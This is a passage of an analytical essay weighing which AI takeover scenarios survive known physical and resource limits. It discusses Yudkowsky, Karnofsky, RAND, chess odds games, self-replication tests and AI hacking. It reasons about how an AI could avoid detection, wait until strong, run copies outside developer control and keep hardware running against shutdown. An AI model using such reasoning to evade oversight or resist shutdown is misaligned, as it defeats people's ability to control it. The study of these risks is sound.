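The prediction also depends on the goal being reachable. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will usually still beat a beginner, because beginners make enough mistakes. But nobody, however skilled, can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop, because no arrangement of those pieces is checkmate. Even a skilled driver can't reach an airport an hour away in ten minutes. Yudkowsky states some of the prediction's conditions himself. He knows Kasparov's goal "within the confines of the chess board", and the visitor must trust that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

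Chance also limits what skill can achieve. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and chess decides the rest. A player who would score 94% at ordinary chess now scores 72%, and one who would have won every game scores only 75%. The role of chance in real life varies from task to task.

Cegłowski offers two cases in which the cleverer side fails. Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s the Australian army tried to massacre emus and the birds outmanoeuvred it. MIRI replies that anyone with an internet connection can hire someone to catch the cat, and that people are easier than cats to influence with words. On the emus, it argues that repeated contests favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Both replies are reasonable, but the first relies on money and a helper as well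 as intelligence, and the second relies on having time to learn.

The chess analogy therefore supports claims about contests much better than claims about absolute feats. A machine with a long record of beating experts at negotiation will probably beat the next expert too. But no number of chess victories shows that a mind could deduce general relativity from three video frames. That task has no opponent to make mistakes, and the frames contain the same information whoever watches them.

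### Supersized machines and ambitious worms

Some critics argue that superintelligence is impossible. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day satire, answers them by "proving" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The paper doesn't name the critics, but most are easy to recognise.

| Argument about size | Argument about intelligence that it resembles |
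|---|---|
| Biologists can't explain how people grow, so nobody can build anything larger | Nobody understands the brain, so nobody can build a better mind |
| "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, so it means nothing | Intelligence has no agreed measure |
| People can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders, so they can already be any size | People can already work out anything a machine can, given enough time and paper |
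| Evolution made people fear large creatures, so the fear is baseless | Fear of AI has psychological or religious origins |
| A machine and a human together are always larger than the machine | People working with machines will always beat machines alone |
| No machine could be "larger than life" | No machine could truly think or feel |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem forbid large machines | Quantum mechanics or Gödel's theorem forbids thinking machines |

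Cranes exist, so an argument with the same form as one in the left-hand column cannot prove anything about intelligence without further support. The fifth argument has already failed in practice. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by 2018 adding a human to the best chess and Go programs no longer improved their play. The seventh starts from a real theorem but draws an unrelated conclusion. Serious writers misuse limits in principle in the same way.

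In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues give a mock explanation of why they try to prove that large machines are impossible, rather than just unlikely soon. They write that many academics who worry about such machines already accept that they are unlikely soon but want to prepare anyway, just as people wear seat belts. This was also a fair point about the AI debate in 2017.

The satire doesn't refute arguments that identify a quantity and show how it limits the result. One such argument applies to size. Doubling every dimension of a walking machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its legs only four times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of leg carries twice the load. After enough doublings, the legs collapse. Machines can be much larger than people, but none made of known materials could be as tall as a mountain and still walk. The arguments for limits on forecasting a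 chaotic system or searching through keys resemble this one, not the seven in the table.

Branwen makes a related point in *Complexity no Bar to AI* with a parable about two worms in a compost heap, each with 302 neurons. Crawlviati believes that much more intelligent creatures could exist. Slimeplicius replies that mazes become exponentially harder as they grow, so extra neurons would bring almost no benefit. Slimeplicius adds that a larger body couldn't feed its cells by diffusion, and that worms can in principle compute anything a cleverer animal can. Crawlviati answers that the difficulty of a maze doesn't show how much faster another creature might solve it. They drop the subject. A week later the farm's owner sells the farm to a developer, and builders pave over the heap.

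Slimeplicius is right about diffusion. The time it takes grows with the square of the distance, so oxygen that spreads a tenth of a millimetre through water in a few seconds would need about a month to spread ten centimetres. But this limits only bodies that rely on diffusion, and larger animals have hearts that pump oxygen around in blood. The worm is also right about the mathematics of mazes but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the builders never had to solve an enormous maze.

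However, the parable is itself an imagined success. Readers accept the ending because they already know that humans exist and can pave over worms. The parable shows that Slimeplicius's reasoning would have misled a worm, but it can't show that a mind as far above humans as humans are above worms is possible, because nobody has observed one.

A current impossibility argument has some of the same weaknesses. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that an intelligence separated from human values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. He concludes that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. In his view, this rules out the scenario in which AIs with very different goals all seek power. There are too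 many combinations to evaluate them all. But chess also has far too many positions to examine, and programs beat every human by examining the promising ones. The argument therefore rules out a perfect planner but not a very good one.

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem because they learn human values and a sense of what is relevant from their training text. That doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model could understand human values without sharing them, as fraudsters do with their victims' values. He also argues that language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Neither the satire nor the parable rebuts this argument, because it is about motives.

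### Replacing the feat

Cegłowski's talk opens with a good example of how to examine an imagined catastrophe. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was legitimate, because two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could do this because the scenario involved a specific reaction governed by laws they understood.

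Feats attributed to superintelligence are seldom so well specified, but the same approach works in four steps:

1. State the feat precisely enough that an observer could tell whether the agent had succeeded.
2. List the resources, information and time that it requires.
3. Check each of these for a limit, and note whether it is a limit in principle, a resource limit or a conditional limit.
4. Replace the feat with the best version that the limits allow, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

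Critics of superintelligence usually stop after the third step, and Branwen's essay explains why that isn't enough. To argue that computing power limits what an AI can do, a critic has to trace the effect from computation to performance on actual tasks, allow for extra resources, and then work out the economic, military or social results.

Newcomb's problem involves a perfect predictor of which boxes a player will take. Predicting this choice requires little more than some knowledge of the player, but perfect accuracy is impossible if some players decide by tossing a coin. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for the other players. If we assume it is 90%, a player who treats the choice as evidence of the prediction can expect $900,000 from taking only the closed box and $101,000 from taking both. Such a player should therefore still take only the closed box when the predictor is imperfect.

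A different argument fails when the perfect predictor is replaced with an imperfect one. Suppose an AI makes a single remark meant to pass through twenty people in turn, and the plan works only if each of them reacts as predicted. A perfect predictor would always succeed. With 90% accuracy at each step and independent errors, the chance that all twenty react as planned is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI can watch what happens and retry each failed step once with the same odds, the chance of success rises to 99% per step and about 82% for the whole chain. But the AI then needs continuing access to the people involved, which the original plan did not require.

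When nobody knows the best possible performance, it is easier to ask how well the agent would have to perform. If no step can be retried, the agent needs 96.6% accuracy at each step for an even chance of completing the twenty-step chain. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough.

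## Does a takeover need any impossible power?

How well an AI would have to perform to take over depends on what counts as success. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that when people estimate the chance of "doom" from AI, some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A takeover involves only the loss of control, so billions of people could survive one, as the people of a conquered country usually do.

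Published takeover scenarios require very different abilities from the AI. We can compare three of them by listing the abilities each requires and giving each ability one of four marks. An ability is *ruled out* if it is impossible in principle, *limited* if it is possible only up to some bound, *unproved* if nobody has shown whether it is possible, and *shown in part* if AI systems or people can already do a weaker version of it.

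### One remark and its consequences

In the first scenario, a confined AI makes a single remark that starts a chain of events ending in factories for deadly molecular machines. AI's ability to influence a listener has been partly demonstrated, but such factories have not been proved possible. The AI could not plan everything in between, because that would require exact forecasts far beyond the prediction horizon. AI Impacts calls the argument ridiculous for this reason, but adds that few people's concerns about AI depend on it.

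Long fixed plans would usually fail even without chaos. The twenty-step plan above had only a 12% chance of success, although each step had a 90% chance. The longest plan with at least an even chance of success has six steps when each step has a 90% chance, 68 steps at 99%, and 692 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a plan about ten times as long. Greater skill can make much longer plans feasible where it reduces errors, but it can't reduce errors about events beyond the prediction horizon.

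An AI that revises its plan and retries failed steps avoids this problem, but each failure may reveal what it is doing. Suppose people notice a failed attempt with probability *d* and then stop the plan for good. The AI completes a step before anyone stops it with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is 90% and people notice one failure in ten, the twenty-step plan succeeds about 80% of the time. If they notice half of the failures, it succeeds 34% of the time, and if they notice all of them, the chance falls back to 12%. The risk at each step depends on how often the AI fails multiplied by how often people notice, so halving either has about the same effect. Even if people notice only one failure in ten, a plan of a hundred steps succeeds only a third of the time.

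### Molecular machines, at once or at the end

Yudkowsky's best-known route to takeover appears in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In it, an AI with internet access designs molecular machines, gets people to make the first parts without knowing what they are for, and eventually produces self-copying machines that kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, so he expects a real one to find something better.

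*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, tells a slower story. An AI called Sable gets copies of itself out of its developer's control, obtains money online and works through people who mostly don't know whom they are helping. It causes a pandemic, after which the survivors depend on AI and robots for much of their work. It develops overwhelming technology only later. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one illustration and don't claim to know how a real takeover would go.

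| Ability | Scenario | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Get people to do physical work for it unknowingly | Both | Shown in part |
| Keep the plan secret until nobody can stop it | Both | Limited, since failures can reveal it |
| Design working molecular machines with few experiments | 2022 | Unproved |
| Build artificial machines that copy themselves | Both, but late in the 2025 story | Unproved, although bacteria do this |
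| Kill everyone at once, at the first attempt | 2022 | Unproved |
| Run copies outside the developer's control | 2025 | Shown in part |
| Earn or steal money online | 2025 | Shown in part |
| Cause a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI | 2025 | Unproved |

The 2022 plan depends entirely on one unproved technology, and the best laboratories can so far place only a few carbon atoms at a time. If the machines need years of experiments, the AI loses its speed and much of its secrecy. Sable, the AI in the later story, could fail to build them and still have control, because people already rely on it. That makes the later story more plausible, but it also has more stages at which people could notice something wrong.

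### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a takeover might not need superintelligence. He imagines AI systems that can do roughly what a remote worker can, and supposes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of whether they would want to for other essays.

The systems' advantage is their number. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run many copies:

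copies for one year = training operations / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year).

If training an AI took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same amount of computation could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The AIs could then earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

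Today's language models would give a much smaller number. Training one takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two. The computation that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 90 trillion. That is enough for about 860,000 copies to talk nonstop for a year at the pace of human speech, around 200 tokens a minute, ignoring the computation needed for reading. This is comparable to the workforce of a very large company, but far smaller than the world's population.

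*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts Karnofsky's number for a different reason. Nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrive within about a year, and many industries might have little use for them. The paper still considers a takeover plausible with fewer copies. But the smaller number changes the argument, because an AI population that starts at 860,000 can outnumber humanity only if people keep supplying it with hardware, which gives them time to notice a problem. People might keep supplying it anyway because the copies would be profitable.

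Most of the abilities in this scenario have been partly demonstrated, including skilled remote work and earning money. Hardware limits the number of copies. Trading, one of Karnofsky's examples, provides limited income because a profitable pattern tends to disappear once other traders exploit it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about markets. Selling ordinary work would avoid that problem. The unproved abilities are coordinating against people on a large scale and keeping the computers running once people want to switch them off.

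### Speed, coordination and software flaws

The takeover in Karnofsky's scenario depends mainly on powers that would not break any known physical law. Speed is the most familiar of these. AI already writes far faster than people, as the persuasion experiments showed, but speed helps less in work that has to wait for physical events.

Copying a model is as easy as copying any other large file, but a copy is useless without a powerful computer to run it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models still had trouble with several harder tasks but have improved considerably since.

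Companies already get copies of AI models to cooperate on tasks that people set. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead model directing several others did 90% better than a single model on the company's internal research test. Teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from extra computation. These agents shared a goal because someone had given them one, so their success is only weak evidence about whether AIs would coordinate against their users.

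Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so each can defend itself against the others' systems. He replies that this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs cared more about a common goal than about the people they worked for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to take this seriously in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds will decide almost everything. Copies with the same values wouldn't have to negotiate, but they would also share weaknesses. A test that exposed one copy's intentions could therefore expose them all.

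Finding software flaws is perhaps the clearest example of a power that requires nothing impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect bug-finder, but an intruder needs only one useful flaw. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and its defenders fix 99% of them. If an intruder has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. The defenders have the advantage of being able to search the code before releasing it and change it afterwards.

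AI systems were already good at hacking in 2025. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In November that year, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. The episode shows skill at hacking, but people chose the targets, so it isn't evidence of any wish to take over.

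### How much is a queen worth?

An AI that turned against humanity would probably start with far fewer resources. Chess games in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing offer a way to measure how far skill can make up for that. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes an early estimate, assuming that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. The program AlphaZero, rated about 3500, should then play like a 1500-rated amateur when it starts without its queen, and a grandmaster should beat it easily.

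titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested the idea as an amateur rated about 1100. On equal terms, the rating formula gives such a player about one chance in 1.3 million of beating the program Stockfish 14. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. The method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. Counting a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the score was 27 to 18, or 50% more. A rook was a much smaller advantage, and it took titotal about 50 games to win one.

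Playing against Stockfish may have made this easier. One reply to *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* points out that such programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will play perfectly, so they have little reason to set traps when they are far behind. Several people outside the main project have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to account for the mistakes strong humans make. The table shows how programs have done against players much better than titotal.

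| Program's handicap | Opponents | Pace | Program's wins, draws and losses | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (Komodo Dragon) | Grandmasters | Not given | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| Rook (Leela) | Club players to masters, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Rook (Leela) | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
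| Queen for a knight (Leela) | Strong titled players | Mostly 3 minutes each | About 300 games | Over 86% |
| Queen for a knight (Leela) | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes each, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 | 41% |

The first row is from *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) and was the best official result at knight odds when the new versions appeared. The rook results are from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), and the last two rows are from *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026). In those two rows, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight.

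The old estimate was badly wrong about fast games. By late 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master, typically rated about 2400, to break even against Leela playing without its queen. Leela's extra strength came from accounting for the opponent as well as from calculating further. It kept positions complicated until people made mistakes, and in the Jerusalem games nobody beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

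The humans did much better with more time. With a rook missing, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in slow ones. Leela Chess Zero's tournament report estimates that in slow games a fair opponent would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Xiong's win also shows that practice helps, since he lost more games than he won on his first day of trying. A superhuman player can therefore overcome a large disadvantage, but it will still lose if the disadvantage is big enough, especially if its opponents have time to think and a chance to learn.

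Repeated contests magnify a difference in skill. In the chess example from *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a player with a 94% chance of winning each game is almost certain to win a five-game match, because they would have to lose at least three games to lose it. But if they had to win every game, they would win only 73% of five-game matches. An AI is in this position if its first discovered failure ends its plan. So are people defending against an AI that can keep trying, if its first success is permanent. Even with a 94% chance of stopping each attempt, they would stop all of twenty attempts only 29% of the time.

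Chess leaves out much that matters in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board, nobody can invent a new piece, and pieces never change sides. titotal thinks secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But an AI discovered early might face every army in the world while still depending on people for electricity, and titotal remarks that it would be hard for the AI to use its intelligence to stop a missile already heading for its server farm.

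Commenters on titotal's essay reply that an intelligent AI wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest. In chess, the handicap is fixed at the start and both sides know the game has begun. A patient AI could work for people, acquire resources legally and avoid conflict until it was no longer at a disadvantage. The chess results therefore apply better to an AI that people catch early than to one that waits, and they can't be used to predict which kind people would face.

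### Killing everyone is harder than taking control

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try to.

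The team considered nuclear weapons, pandemics and deliberate overheating of the planet. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. They couldn't tell whether a pandemic was a likely extinction threat, but did not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team accepted overheating as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, although it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

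RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because its benefits matter to people and the danger is highly uncertain.

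The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the RAND study examines the wrong threat. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals, including human extinction.

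The distinction is right, but the example is weaker than it seems. The German army had been fighting inside the Netherlands for four days by then and was threatening to bomb more cities. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to bombing over the following year, more than six times the Dutch loss as a share of population, and didn't surrender. People give up when they see no prospect of successful resistance, and the number of deaths this takes varies widely. A commenter on the reply also objects that it never describes a concrete strategy for an AI to succeed, and that RAND had deliberately chosen to study only extinction.

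RAND's list of requirements for extinction changes if the AI seeks control instead. The AI no longer needs to aim to kill everyone. It also doesn't have to survive without human maintainers, provided it can keep enough of them working, as occupying powers have done. It still needs influence over physical systems and people, and it has to prevent people from regaining control. Keeping control may be the hardest part, since occupations often end.

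An essay in Noema disputes the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones, and denies that superior intelligence is the key factor in such extinctions. Humans exterminated the dodo but have never got rid of rats. But humans did take control of most of the land that dodos and rats lived on, so the objection applies better to extinction than to takeover.

A second RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), treats loss of control as something to prepare for. It describes an exercise in which participants had to respond to an imaginary robot insurgency, and concludes that a successful response would depend on what people had built beforehand. Its priorities are rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Vermeer also co-wrote this report, so his doubts about extinction evidently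 didn't lead him to dismiss lesser dangers.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts, and that it is clearer to speak of capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. An extremely capable AI could still have little power if people withheld access to money, machinery and important decisions.

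Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. An organisation would want to see a system do minor tasks reliably before trusting it with major ones, which should expose a badly behaved AI early. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

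The first prediction still held in summer 2026, but barely, because the best forecasting bots had matched professionals. Nobody has tested the second. But a takeover might require neither ability. An AI that forecasts no better than the experts still has the advantages of speed and numbers, and one that can't persuade people to act against their interests may be able to pay or deceive them.

Their reliance on a good record is also questionable. Reliable work at small tasks shows that a system can do them, but not what it would do with more power. Karnofsky compares the danger to a civil war, in which people may quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. Organisations also don't always wait for a long record. By 2025 many programmers were letting AI agents run commands on their own computers.

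The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI would begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems would make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. This is too sweeping, because no amount of self-improvement would let an AI send a signal faster than light or predict a chaotic system indefinitely. The reply is a reasonable warning about resource limits and about judgements based on today's systems, but that warning depends on a forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

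oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, wrote a further reply a year after the original essay. She suggests that it stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true, herself included. That may explain its appeal, but it isn't evidence against it. Her objection that control will need technical progress is more substantial, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that it won't.

The two sides also disagree about how long AI will stay near human level. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that it is unlikely to stay there long, because the birth canal limits the size of human brains, while computers can grow far more easily. A commenter on *The Problem* replies that if AIs about as good as people at most remote work exist for several years first, the world will be very different by the time people build stronger ones. Defenders could use the earlier systems to find software flaws and watch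 the newer ones. Barak and Edelman also rely on such help when they hope that people with AI advisers can compete with AI. Their hope would fail if the advisers sided with the AI they were supposed to watch.

The disagreement is therefore more about access and trust than about the limits of intelligence. It concerns who gives AI systems control of what, how soon they do so, and whether the systems people rely on for defence are loyal.

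### Replacing each power with a weaker one

The table applies the replacement test to the main powers that takeover scenarios assume. A scenario "survives" if no known limit rules out its conclusion after the substitution, even if the scenario is unlikely.

| Claimed power | Limit that applies | Grade of limit | Weaker substitute | Does the scenario survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a long chain of events from one remark | Prediction horizon | In principle | Short forecasts, with corrections after each step | Not as told; it needs continuing access and a low risk of discovery |
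| Learn physics from a few images | Too little information | Resource | Reading human records | Yes |
| Persuade anyone of anything | Some people never listen or can't change course | In principle if taken literally; otherwise unknown | Choosing receptive people, paying or deceiving | Yes, unless it depends on one particular person |
| Break any cipher | Energy and time for trying keys; hardness of the underlying problems | In principle for the one-time pad; resource or conditional for others | Finding flaws in software and in how people use it | Yes |
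| Find every software flaw | Rice's theorem | In principle | Finding one useful flaw before the defenders | Yes, but defenders can use AI too |
| Build molecular machines from theory in days | Cost of exact calculation; time for experiments | Conditional and resource | Slower development, or existing technology | The 2022 plan fails as told; the 2025 story can continue without them |
| Improve itself without end | Energy, matter and the speed of light; time per round | In principle for infinity; resource for the pace | Many copies at about human level | Yes, if they coordinate and keep their hardware |
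| Kill everyone | Scattered survivors; dependence on human maintainers | Resource | Taking control while most people live | Yes as a takeover; extinction would need further steps |
| Win whatever the odds | A large enough disadvantage in resources | Resource | Avoiding conflict until the disadvantage shrinks | Yes, if people don't notice in time |
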